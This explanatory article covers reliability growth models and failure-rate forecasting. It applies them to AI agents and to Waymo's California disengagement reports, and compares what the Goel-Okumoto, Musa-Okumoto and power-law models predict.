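# Forecasting when AI agents reach human-level reliability from failure-rate trends

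## What a failure-rate forecast consists of

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a product does its job for a set length of time under set conditions. To make a failure-rate forecast, engineers count how often a product fails in testing, fix the faults they find, track the falling failure rate, and extend the trend to estimate when the product will be reliable enough. Some people now apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars and to AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. For both, the usual standard is failing no more often than a person doing the same work.

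*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, traces the vocabulary of failure rates to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed the rates to set their prices. Methods for forecasting improvement came later. In 1964 an engineer named Duane plotted the failures of complex aircraft accessories against cumulative test time, with both axes logarithmic, and got roughly straight lines. *Reliability Growth* (2015), the National Research Council's review of how the US military uses such methods, credits that observation with starting the field. It also describes the routine that produces the improvement, which defense engineers call "test, analyze, and fix": run the system, trace each failure to its cause, change the design, and run it again. A reliability growth model is a statistical model of how failures become rarer over those cycles.

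### Failures, exposure and rates

Suppose a company tests an agent that handles customer refunds. Over 3,000 hours of operation it logs 12 failures. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its specification requires. NIST lets the reliability engineer and the customer decide which events qualify. The refund company might count only wrong payments, or it might also count a correct payment that the agent made after opening an account it had no permission to open, which would raise the count above 12.

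Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Here it is 3,000 agent hours; for a car it is usually measured in miles. Dividing failures by exposure gives the failure intensity, 12/3,000 = 0.004 failures per hour. The inverse is the mean exposure between failures, 250 hours. If the next version works twice as fast and makes the same number of mistakes per refund, its failures per hour double but its failures per refund stay the same. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster has to pick one unit of exposure and keep to it.

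To get from an average to a probability, engineers usually assume a Poisson process. This is a model of random events in which the number of failures in one stretch of use is independent of the number in any other, and the expected number in a stretch is the rate added up over its length. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through t hours without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt),

which NIST's *Exponential* page gives as the simplest of all lifetime models. With λ = 0.004, the refund agent completes an eight-hour shift without failing 97% of the time and a 40-hour week 85% of the time. It gets through 250 hours only 37% of the time, so a mean of 250 hours between failures is no promise of 250 clean hours.

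Twelve failures also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. NIST points out that the precision of such an estimate depends on the number of failures seen, and that a longer test or more units cannot make up for having too few. A standard 95% interval around a Poisson count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, so the refund agent's true mean exposure between failures could be from about 143 to 484 hours.

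Testers also assume "expediently" that the failure rate is constant (Roltsch, 2024, *The Robust Classical MTBF Test*), but engineers repairing a product are trying to lower its rate. If 7 of the 12 failures came in the first thousand hours, 3 in the second and 2 in the third, with fixes in between, the overall average is still 0.004 per hour, but the latest block suggests 0.002. A Poisson process whose rate changes in this way is called non-homogeneous, and the most common reliability growth model in US defense work is of this type.

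### Two clocks

Two different kinds of time run through any discussion of an agent's failures, and people often mix them up.

A failure-rate forecast involves two time scales, development time and task time. Development time covers months and thousands of test hours, and the system changes throughout as developers repair it. Reliability growth models describe failures over this period. Task time starts from zero each time the agent begins a job, which a single fixed version works through and may fail at any step. Survival models, which statisticians also use for patients and machine parts, describe failures within a task.

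Within a task, the relevant quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next small stretch given no failure so far. NIST reserves "hazard rate" for the first failures of items that nobody repairs, and calls it incorrect to use the term for a system that returns to service after each fix. For repaired systems, it uses "rate of occurrence of failures", another name for failure intensity. Both measures apply to an agent because developers repair it between versions, but nobody repairs it partway through a task.

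Part of the confusion arises because the standard growth curve has the same mathematical form as the hazard rate of the Weibull distribution, a popular lifetime model. Some engineers used to call the growth model a "Weibull process", an association the National Research Council rejects. In the growth model, the failure intensity falls only during development. When development stops, the finished version keeps failing at the constant rate it has reached. If the refund company freezes its agent at 0.002 failures per hour, a 20-hour job succeeds 96% of the time, and the nineteenth hour of that job is exactly as risky as the first.

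A real agent's hazard may not be constant within a task. It might rise as the task goes on because the agent loses track of what it is doing, or the agent might fail mostly near the start.

Mixing failures per hour with failures per job can hide progress. An agent with a hazard of 0.004 per hour fails about 4% of ten-hour jobs. If the hazard halves and customers respond by giving the agent twenty-hour jobs, it still fails about 4% of them. Statistical models of single failures and lifetimes also do not apply directly to a record in which the same system fails repeatedly. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) finds this limitation in earlier work on AI reliability.

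### The five parts

A forecast of human-level reliability needs five things, and the refund agent can supply a toy version of each.

1. The failure record. The company has 7, 3 and 2 failures in successive blocks of a thousand hours.
2. The curve. Failures that halve with every block would give 7, 3.5 and 1.75, which is close to the record. The same curve puts 0.9 failures in the fourth block and 0.4 in the fifth.
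3. The assumption about future conditions of use. The company supposes that next season's refund requests will resemble the ones it tested.
4. The human target. Say that clerks doing the same work fail once in 2,000 hours, or 0.5 times per thousand. The curve gets below that in the fifth block.
5. The conversion to a calendar date. The curve runs in agent hours. At 500 hours of testing a month, the fifth block begins in two months and ends in four.

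So the agent matches the clerks within four months. The arithmetic is easy, and any of the five parts can sink it.

If the agent had not improved and the 12 recorded failures had fallen across the three blocks by chance, the first block would still have at least five more failures than the last about one time in eighteen. The record is therefore suggestive evidence of a trend, but a weak basis for extrapolating it. The company should also expect less than one failure in the fifth block, so the test meant to show parity will have few or no failures to measure. NIST calls this the paradox of reliability analysis, because the failures needed to prove a product's reliability become harder to collect as the product improves.

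A change in the conditions of use can make a forecast wrong even if the failure-rate curve behind it was sound. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat. Its measured reliability may drop even though it has fewer faults than before. Growth models generally assume that the repairs are the only change between tests.

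Forecasting by calendar date is especially risky for agents. A company can run a hundred copies at once and accumulate 50,000 hours in a month, but it cannot diagnose and fix faults a hundred times faster. A curve that looks steady when plotted against operating hours can therefore stall when plotted against months. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, the Department of Defense's handbook on managing reliability growth, lists the turnaround time of fixes among the factors that set the growth rate, and plots growth against test time and calendar time separately.

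### Who makes these forecasts, and for what

Defense programs have the most formal forecasting practice. Their engineers use reliability growth models to plan how much testing to do, estimate how reliable a system is today, and judge whether it will meet its requirement before deployment. If reliability falls short of the planned curve, the options listed in the handbook include revising the schedule, adding tests or funding, and stopping the program until the system reaches an interim goal. In practice, though, the National Research Council reports that the military often fields urgently needed systems before anyone has shown that they are reliable enough.

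Forecasts about AI agents come mostly from research groups and individuals, who rely mainly on data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each test task, then fit an S-shaped curve relating an agent's chance of success to that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. Forecasters extrapolate the growth of this number. In the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month of making forecasts on software engineering, the researcher already thought them much too conservative. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, takes a faster recent trend to suggest artificial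 general intelligence in about three years. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions a model its staff built to forecast when AI will do nearly all AI research.

Like failure-rate forecasts, task-length forecasts have a record of past results, a fitted curve and a predicted date. Forecasters measure a task's length by how long it takes people, but they don't ask how often those people fail. Tracking the length of tasks that agents complete 50% of the time shows which tasks agents can attempt, but it does not directly predict when an agent will fail as rarely as a human clerk.

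The date an agent reaches human-level reliability matters to whoever decides whether a person should keep checking its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that organizations set minimum reliability scores before moving an agent from pilot to production. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

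### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Much of that judgment depends on the word "unpredictably", because two agents can have the same average accuracy on a benchmark and fail in different ways. Suppose both score 90% on a hundred tasks, but the first fails the same ten tasks every time, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on any attempt. If every task is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five attempts at 90 of the tasks, and the second does so on about 59. The first agent's owner can learn which ten tasks to give to a person, but the second agent's owner has to check everything.

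Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a measure. For each task they take the success rate p over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second, at its true success rate, scores 0.64. They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, much less than accuracy. Their measures are not failure rates either. An agent that fails every task on every attempt also scores 1 for consistency, because p = 0 gives the same result as p = 1. They intend the scores to complement accuracy, but a forecaster cannot get failures per hour or per mile directly from either.

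Accuracy also leaves out severity and time. It counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. Even a very high benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent will keep working over a period of use. NIST compares quality at the start of use to a snapshot and reliability to a motion picture, and a benchmark score is like the snapshot.

### What a claim has to state

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review from September 2026, is the most direct attempt to bring the older discipline to AI. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that engineers can begin with the established statistical methods once they redefine the terms. Retraining a model or tightening its permissions counts as a repair, and exposure can be measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls (each a single use of an outside program by the agent). They also say that anyone who makes a reliability claim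 must state the failure definition, the operating envelope and the evidence together.

Their definition of failure is broad. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They count this as a system failure even though no component has obviously broken. They also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and count an agent as successful if it stops and asks for help because it detects that its reasoning is incomplete. Many people would score the last two cases the other way. The same log would then produce two different failure rates, and trends fitted to those rates would give different forecast dates.

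The operating envelope covers the intended users, the inputs, the tools, and how much change or hostility the system should withstand. The evidence combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards. Pan and colleagues hold that this evidence is no longer valid once the model, its reference documents or its tools change.

That last rule still allows forecasting, as long as claims about safety are kept separate from claims about the rate of improvement. A growth curve exists only because the system keeps changing, so most of its points come from versions whose evidence has lapsed. Those old failures are little evidence of whether today's version is safe to release, but they can still show how fast the developers have been removing faults, provided that the definition, the exposure unit and the envelope stayed the same throughout. Pan and colleagues can fit a trend to self-driving cars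 in California because the companies had to report their miles along with their failures.

Nobody has such a record for agents. Registries of AI incidents collect accounts of failures, which are good for studying causes, but they omit how much use was successful, so they can't be used to estimate rates. Controlled tests log every attempt, but the tasks are simulated and researchers often plant the faults. Pan and colleagues found no public field log that tracks agents over time and records, for each failure, the hours worked, the version running and the repair that followed.

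## How reliability growth models turn past failures into a forecast

The refund company predicted when its agent would match its clerks by assuming that the number of failures halves with each block of a thousand hours. Its record fits at least as well if total failures grow with the square root of the hours, which gives expected counts of 6.9, 2.9 and 2.2 for the three blocks, compared with the recorded 7, 3 and 2. But under the square-root curve, the failure rate does not fall to the clerks' 0.5 per thousand hours until hour 48,000. At 500 hours of testing a month, that takes another seven and a half years instead of four months.

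The halving curve is a Goel-Okumoto model, and the square-root curve is a power law. Engineers have built many such models since the 1960s. The models differ mainly in how much each repair is assumed to improve the system.

### Duane's line and Crow's process

Duane's 1964 data came from hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. NIST's *Duane plots* describes his graph, which has one point for each failure and is drawn on log-log paper. The vertical axis shows the total hours so far divided by the number of failures so far, a running estimate of the mean time between failures. The horizontal axis shows total hours. If the system is improving, the points mostly rise.

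The straight line that Duane saw on log-log paper is a power law. Writing M(t) for the expected number of failures by hour t,

M(t) = a·t^β,

where a sets the scale and β sets the trend. If β is below 1 the system is improving, if it equals 1 the failure rate is constant, and if it is above 1 the system is getting worse. The current failure intensity is the slope of this curve:

λ(t) = aβ·t^(β−1) = β × M(t)/t.

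The current failure rate is the average rate to date multiplied by β. If β is 0.5 and a system has averaged one failure every 10 hours, it now fails about once every 20 hours.

In 1974 Crow extended Duane's line to account for how far a real record might scatter around it. He treated the failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process with the intensity above, which let engineers put confidence limits on their estimates and test whether the curve fitted. The US Army's materiel analysts popularized his approach, which defense engineers call the power-law, Crow or AMSAA model.

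The formula describes a pattern that Duane observed, and nothing in it refers to faults or repairs. In *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, Abdel-Ghaly (1986) points out that the failure rate is infinite at hour zero and reaches zero only after infinite time, though he considers both defects minor. The National Research Council's more practical objection is that reliability in the model improves continuously, even while a test is running and nobody has changed the design. Real systems improve in steps, when engineers install the fixes.

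### Models that count faults

Software does not wear out. It fails when an input reaches a defect that was there all along, so the people who first modeled software tried to describe the stock of defects directly. In 1972 Jelinski and Moranda assumed that a program starts with N faults, that every fault causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers remove a fault, instantly and completely, as soon as it causes a failure. Before the i-th failure the program still has N − i + 1 faults, so its failure rate is

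λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1).

Plotted against the number of repairs, this is a staircase with equal steps that reaches zero at the N-th repair.

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, replaced the staircase with a smooth non-homogeneous Poisson process:

M(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt)), λ(t) = Nb·e^(−bt).

The cumulative count levels off at N, which now stands for the expected total number of failures, and the rate decays exponentially. The rate equals b × (N − M(t)), so each fault expected to remain contributes a fixed amount, b. Abdel-Ghaly shows that if the initial number of faults in the Jelinski-Moranda model follows a Poisson distribution, the result is the Goel-Okumoto process.

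John Musa of Bell Labs used the same exponential formula under the name "basic execution-time model". The version in Musa and Ackerman's *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) relaxes the repair rule by allowing imperfect or late corrections, as long as the average improvement per correction stays the same and nobody counts repeat failures from a fault that hasn't been fixed yet.

The models' weak point is that they assume every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. A fault that common inputs trigger will show up early, and removing it will lower the failure rate a lot, while one that needs a rare combination of inputs may take years to appear, and removing it will barely change the rate. *Software reliability*, a report in NASA's archive, describes an experiment that ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate each fault's failure rate. According to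 the report, the rates varied widely enough to invalidate many of the popular models.

That variation makes the forecast too optimistic. *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, by Littlewood and Sofer, explains this geometrically. If early repairs remove the big faults, a graph of failure rate against number of repairs drops steeply and then flattens. The Jelinski-Moranda model fits a straight line to that curve, and by the end of the record the line is below the curve. The model therefore underestimates the failure rate, an error Littlewood and Sofer found in almost every data set they analyzed.

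### Models with diminishing returns

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, built the diminishing returns into the formula. Each failure, with the repair that follows, reduces the failure rate by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount:

λ = λ₀·e^(−θM),

where λ₀ is the starting rate and θ is roughly the fraction removed each time. Since λ is also the speed at which M grows, this is a differential equation, and its solution is

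M(t) = (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ₀θt), λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt).

After a long time the rate falls in inverse proportion to t, much more slowly than an exponential. The count of failures never levels off, so the model has no last fault. In the NASA experiment, the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of errors corrected, which gives the model some support. Musa and Ackerman recommend the model especially when the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions a system meets in use, is very uneven. Testers then quickly find the faults in the few operations that get most of the use, but find the faults elsewhere slowly.

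A decade earlier, Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, had started from the programmer's uncertainty. Someone who has just fixed a bug does not know whether it was a large one or a small one, or whether the fix has introduced another. In their model the time to the i-th failure is exponential, but its rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, with shape α and a second parameter ψ(i) that changes with each repair. Averaging over the unknown rate gives

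P(no failure for t hours) = [ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t)]^α.

Abdel-Ghaly uses ψ(i) = c₁ + c₂i. If c₂ is positive, the failure rates tend to fall from one repair to the next, though any particular repair can make the program worse. If c₂ is negative, the program is deteriorating, which the Jelinski-Moranda model cannot represent. The predicted rate, α/(ψ(i) + t), also falls while the program runs without failing, because time without a failure is evidence that the last repair was good.

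When α is above 1, the average gap between failures exists and grows linearly with the number of failures. Total time therefore grows with the square of the failure count, so failures accumulate with the square root of time. In the long run, this model, which is built on uncertainty about individual bug fixes, comes close to Duane's line with β = 0.5.

All the growth curves so far are concave, meaning that failures come fastest at the beginning. Sometimes they don't, because a test team needs weeks to learn where to look. S-shaped models allow for a slow start. The most common is the Gompertz curve,

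M(t) = G·k^(c^t),

with k and c between 0 and 1 and G the eventual number of failures. At t = 0 the formula gives Gk failures instead of none, so Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, subtract that amount. If k is small, the failure rate rises until the count reaches about 37% of G and then falls, eventually as an exponential. A forecaster who fits the curve before the bend has very little evidence about G.

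### Estimating the parameters

Each formula has two or three unknown numbers. The usual way to find them is maximum likelihood, which selects the values under which the recorded failures would have been most probable. For the power law the answer is short enough to compute by hand. If a test runs for T hours and the failures come at times t₁ to tₙ, then

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ), a = n/T^β.

When failures are spread evenly over the test, the average of ln(T/tᵢ) is about 1, so β is also about 1 and there is no trend. If the failures cluster near the start, the average rises and β falls.

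Most of the other models need a computer search to estimate their parameters, and the search can go wrong. The Jelinski-Moranda model estimates an infinite number of faults whenever a straight line fitted to the times between failures doesn't slope upward. Littlewood and Sofer found that the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures of a real system from a collection Musa had published. For another system, the model estimated after each failure from the 25th to the 38th that no faults remained, so its estimate of the total rose by one each time. Littlewood and Sofer got better results from a Bayesian version, which starts with prior beliefs about the parameters and updates them, but its predictions were still too optimistic in most cases.

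The main alternative, least squares, picks the curve that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the recorded cumulative counts. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used it because California's data on self-driving cars gave monthly mileage, not the distance at each event. But each cumulative total includes all earlier failures, so an unlucky month raises every later point and the usual error bars are too narrow. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, tried both methods on releases from the computer maker Tandem. A variant of least squares gave him the best single estimates, but he preferred maximum likelihood for confidence intervals.

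### One record, three forecasts

Suppose a system has failed 100 times in 1,000 hours and now fails 0.05 times an hour, half its average rate of 0.1. Three of the models have two parameters, and these figures are enough to set them. Each fitted model then gives an estimate of when the failure rate will have fallen tenfold, to 0.005 per hour.

For the power law, β is the current failure rate divided by the average rate, which is 0.5 here. The failure rate is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the hours, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many hours, or 100,000 in total.

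In the Goel-Okumoto model, the ratio of the current failure rate to the average rate is x/(e^x − 1), where x = 1000b. This ratio equals 0.5 when x = 1.256, so b = 0.001256 per hour and N = 100/(1 − e^(−1.256)), or about 140 failures in all. The failure rate declines exponentially, so it takes ln(10)/b = 1,833 more hours to fall tenfold, for a total of about 2,800 hours.

For the Musa-Okumoto model, with u = 1 + 1000λ₀θ, the ratio is (u − 1)/(u·ln u), which equals 0.5 when u = 4.92. This gives θ = ln(u)/100 = 0.0159 and λ₀ = 0.05u = 0.246 failures per hour. The rate has fallen another tenfold at about 12,300 hours, when 1 + λ₀θt reaches 49.2.

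| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by hour 100 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| Failures by hour 500 | 65 | 68 | 71 |
| Failures by hour 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Failures from hour 1,000 to 2,000 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Total hours when the rate reaches 0.005 | 2,800 | 12,300 | 100,000 |
| Further failures before then | 36 | 145 | 900 |

The dates differ because the models make different assumptions about how much each repair lowers the failure rate. In Goel-Okumoto, each repair lowers the hourly rate by 0.00126, which is 2.5% of the present rate and a larger percentage of every later one. In Musa-Okumoto, each repair lowers the rate by 1.6%. In the power law, the hundredth repair lowers it by 1% and the thousandth by 0.1%. A Littlewood-Verrall model in which the average gap between failures grows by 0.2 hours with each failure matches the same two numbers and, like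 the power law, gives about 100,000 hours.

More data from the same test would not quickly show which model is right. Chance moves the count at hour 500 by about five in either direction, which is enough to make 65, 68 and 71 hard to tell apart. The first hundred hours separate the power law from the other two, but engineers already know that the power law is unrealistic near hour zero, so a poor fit there is easy to excuse. Another thousand hours of testing might rule out Goel-Okumoto, but it would probably not distinguish the expected counts of 37 and 41, which belong to forecasts that differ by a factor of eight.

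Even if the power law is right, the range of forecast dates is wide. With 100 failures, a 95% interval for β runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. The failure rate falls to 0.005 per hour after 32,000 hours if β is 0.4, but only after 500,000 hours if β is 0.6.

This is roughly why the National Research Council accepts growth models only for some uses. It considers them reasonable for budgeting test hours before a program starts, if planners take β from similar systems, and for tracking reliability during testing, if someone has checked the assumptions. It does not support using them to predict when a system will meet its requirement unless they have first been comprehensively validated. The panel expects such validations to regularly show the models failing "past the very near future." *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019)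 addresses the same problem by relying on no single model and scoring each one on its earlier forecasts.

### What the models assume in common

Switching curves does not help if the failure record is misleading. All of these models rely on four conditions, and the 1,000-hour example shows how much each can matter.

For the forecast to hold, repairs must keep working about as well as they have so far, but they need not be perfect. If one fix in five has always failed, the fitted curve already reflects that. The forecast becomes less reliable if later fixes are worse than earlier ones, or if developers add new features along with the fixes. The National Research Council notes that new features can make measured reliability fall even when the old repairs have held. Replacing the AI model is even harder to treat as a repair. Some faults also never get repaired because the fix would cost too much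 or isn't feasible. If such faults cause 0.01 of the 0.05 failures per hour in the example, the rate will never reach 0.005, even though all three curves give a date when it would.

A second model common in defense work handles this case better. It gives each type of failure its own rate and separates the types that engineers will fix from those they won't. A fix lowers the rate for its type by a fraction that experts estimate, so reliability improves in steps and has a ceiling, which engineers call the growth potential. A program manager can use the ceiling to see when no amount of further testing will meet the requirement without a redesign. But the calculated ceiling is wrong if the experts' fractions are wrong, and it comes out too high if the calculation leaves out failure types nobody has seen yet.

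Testing also has to resemble use. Musa and Ackerman ask testers to draw their test cases at random, in the proportions of the operational profile. In practice, testers avoid repeating tests, so they find more failures per hour than they would in normal use. Musa and Ackerman correct for this with a "testing-compression factor". In their example the factor is two, so they expect half as many failures per hour in the field as in testing. If the same factor applied to the 1,000-hour system, a field rate of 0.005 would correspond to a test rate of 0.01, and the three forecasts would fall to about 2,300, 6,000 and 25,000 hours. A twofold error in the factor would therefore change the power law's forecast fourfold.

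Defense planners usually have the opposite worry, that tests are too gentle. In a typical planning curve shown by the National Research Council, the goal at the end of development is 90 hours between failures. Planners expect this to drop to 81 hours in realistic operational tests, and the requirement is 65. A constant mismatch like this shifts the level of the curve. Changing the test conditions partway through, such as moving from cold tests to hot ones, is worse because it alters the trend.

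The models also need failures to be independent. If one fault causes a burst of failures before anyone removes it, the log gains many entries but only one piece of information. If the 100 failures really came in 25 bursts of four, the interval for β would be twice as wide, from 0.3 to 0.7, and the power law's date could be anywhere between 13,000 and 6.6 million hours. The central estimate would not change. Littlewood and Sofer saw signs of this problem in Musa's data, where successive gaps between failures seemed to be correlated, and they suspected that poor fixes were the cause.

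Finally, the exposure has to measure how much work the system did. "A piece of software that is never executed never fails," Musa and Ackerman write, and they recommend counting processor time. Wood compared calendar time, the number of test cases and processor time at Tandem, and only processor time gave credible results. The number of test cases was a poor measure because some suites ran a hundred tests in an hour, while other single tests took a day and were more likely to find a failure. If an agent was busy for all of its logged hours last month but is idle for half of them this month, its measured failure rate halves without any repair, and the forecast date comes out too early.

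### From exposure to dates

Turning 12,300 hours into a date requires a second forecast of how fast the hours will accumulate. Hong and colleagues model a car's expected events per day as its event rate per thousand miles multiplied by the thousands of miles it drives that day.

If the 1,000-hour system continues to run for 500 hours a month, Goel-Okumoto predicts a tenfold fall in the failure rate in less than four months, Musa-Okumoto in almost two years and the power law in more than sixteen years. If monthly hours instead double every year, the Goel-Okumoto forecast hardly changes, but the Musa-Okumoto forecast shortens to about fourteen months and the power-law forecast to 3.6 years. The power-law forecast shortens by more than twelve years solely because of the assumption about test hours, which is independent of the failure record.

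When operating hours accumulate faster, monthly failures can rise even as the failure rate per hour falls, which can confuse anyone tracking progress by month. Under the power law with doubling hours, the system fails about 23 times in the first month and about 31 times in the last, although its failure rate per hour has dropped by 90%.

Developers also need time to repair the faults. Musa, in *Software Reliability Modeling*, argues that the growth curve should be measured in processor time, and he adds a separate model of the debugging process to convert that time into dates. The second model requires data on the project's resources, which he thought urgently needed collecting. He rated the methods of the time "good" at estimating present reliability and "fair" at estimating future reliability.

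An example in Musa and Ackerman's paper shows both steps. A system had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time, accumulated over 73 days. The program's best estimate was that the system needed another 4.9 processor hours, or 3.3 days, to reach its target. The 95% limits were 2.0 to 10.2 hours, or 0.9 to 9.5 days. The number of days per processor hour varies. In most of the published table, the number of days is proportional to the number of failures still expected, at about one and a half failures a day, as it would be if repair work determined the schedule.

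Musa and Ackerman suggest that a manager with a fixed release date can instead estimate the failure rate to expect by then. For the 1,000-hour system at 500 hours a month, the power law predicts 0.014 failures per hour after two years, Musa-Okumoto predicts 0.0047, and Goel-Okumoto predicts one failure in 70 million hours.

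## Growth models fitted to self-driving car disengagements

Researchers can use California's reports on self-driving cars to fit these models to an AI system and then check them against later results. The state has required the reports since 2014, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Every company that tests on public roads reports its yearly miles and its disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver or the car's own system switched the automated driving off. Merkel and three other teams fitted growth models to reports that ended in 2017 or 2019. The reports now run through November 2025.

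Disengagements are a poor measure of safety, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues, and the regulator proposes to replace them. But they happen often enough that a curve can be fitted to them.

### Waymo's record

Most of the fits use data from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Each reporting period in the table ends in November and covers one year, except the first, which covers 14 months. The table leaves out 2022 and 2024, and it excludes commercial service, which California exempts from disengagement reports.

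| | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1,271,587 | about 115 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

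Waymo's disengagement rate fell by a factor of nine between the 2015 and 2018 reports. Over the next seven years it fell by only 43%, and not steadily.

Nearly all of the first big drop came from disengagements in which the car detected a fault in itself. In its filing, Waymo (2016) reported these separately from disengagements in which the driver chose to take over. The rate of detected faults fell by 89% in a year, from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while the rate of driver takeovers fell by 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. A single curve fitted to the total therefore combines a steep decline that was nearly over with a slower one that accounted for most of the remaining disengagements. By 2023 drivers initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024).

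The testing also changed. Waymo drove fewer miles in California in 2017 because it was concentrating on Phoenix, as The Robot Report noted at the time. In a blog post about its 2018 results, Waymo (2019) wrote that new territory and new skills would bring new disengagements. Its disengagement rate nearly quadrupled in 2021, which it attributed to introducing a new vehicle. A few months into that reporting year, just after publishing its best result, Waymo had said that a yearly rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance" (quoted in Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

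### Merkel's fits to Waymo and Cruise

Merkel had the reports through 2017. Twenty companies filed that year, but only Waymo and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had driven enough miles to analyze. Waymo had logged over 1.4 million miles since 2014 and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015, while the next largest program had fewer than 10,000. For each company, Merkel plotted total disengagements against total miles, one point per month, and fitted Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz curves. He counted every reported disengagement, including any that a driver made purely as a precaution.

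Musa-Okumoto fitted better. Its standard error, Merkel's measure of how far the points lie from the curve, was 2.5 for both companies, compared with 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise under Gompertz. Neither company's record had the slow start that Gompertz allows for. (The 2.5 for Waymo looks too small to be an average miss in disengagements, since no Musa-Okumoto curve comes within eight of all three of Waymo's year-end totals. The ranking of the curves may still be right.)

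A good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future, so Merkel also fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared them with the rest. His software could not find a plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa-Okumoto curve predicted too few later disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. A Musa-Okumoto curve through Waymo's first two yearly totals also predicts too few, about 40 disengagements in 2017 compared with the 63 Waymo reported.

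Merkel judged the predictions "surprisingly good" given how much the data left out, and suggested that companies could use such curves to estimate how much more testing they need. He tested the curves on only two companies, with one holdout period each, and the errors went in opposite directions, so his test could not establish how far ahead the curves predict accurately.

Merkel published no fitted parameters, but with the later reports included, Waymo's yearly totals are enough for a similar fit. Waymo had a cumulative 341 disengagements after 424,331 miles and 528 after 1,412,744 miles. The Musa-Okumoto curve through those two points starts at λ₀ = 2.59 disengagements per thousand miles, with θ = 0.0059, so each disengagement and its repair lower the rate by about 0.6%. Maximum likelihood on the three yearly counts gives almost the same curve. A Goel-Okumoto curve and a power law with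 β = 0.36 can also be fitted to the same two points.

The next table shows all three models' forecasts from November 2017 onward, based on the miles Waymo later drove. The forecasts for 2023 and 2025 are upper limits because they leave out the miles driven in 2022 and 2024, which would have lowered the predicted rates further.

| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Power law | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
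| 2018 | 21 | 105 | 139 | about 115 |
| 2019 | 1 | 72 | 114 | about 110 |
| 2020 | 0 | 24 | 41 | 21 |
| 2021 | 0 | 66 | 127 | 292 |
| 2023 | 0 | at most 71 | at most 156 | 212 |
| 2025 | 0 | at most 46 | at most 115 | 174 |

Goel-Okumoto predicted only 22 more disengagements in total, but Waymo had about 115 in the following year alone. The other two curves did reasonably well for three years. Musa-Okumoto predicted 201 disengagements from 2018 through 2020 and the power law predicted 294, while Waymo reported about 246. From 2021 on, both curves' predictions were too low.

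These forecasts also use the actual mileage as an input. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to predict it, including that Waymo would drive twice as far in 2019 as in 2020.

The choice of curve matters even more in forecasting when a system will reach a target. In November 2017, Goel-Okumoto would have predicted that Waymo would reach 100,000 miles per disengagement after a total of 2.1 million test miles, Musa-Okumoto after 17 million and the power law after 85 million. Waymo passed 2.1 million miles during 2018, when it was averaging 11,017 miles per disengagement. By November 2025 it had driven more than 14 million miles, and its average was 19,234.

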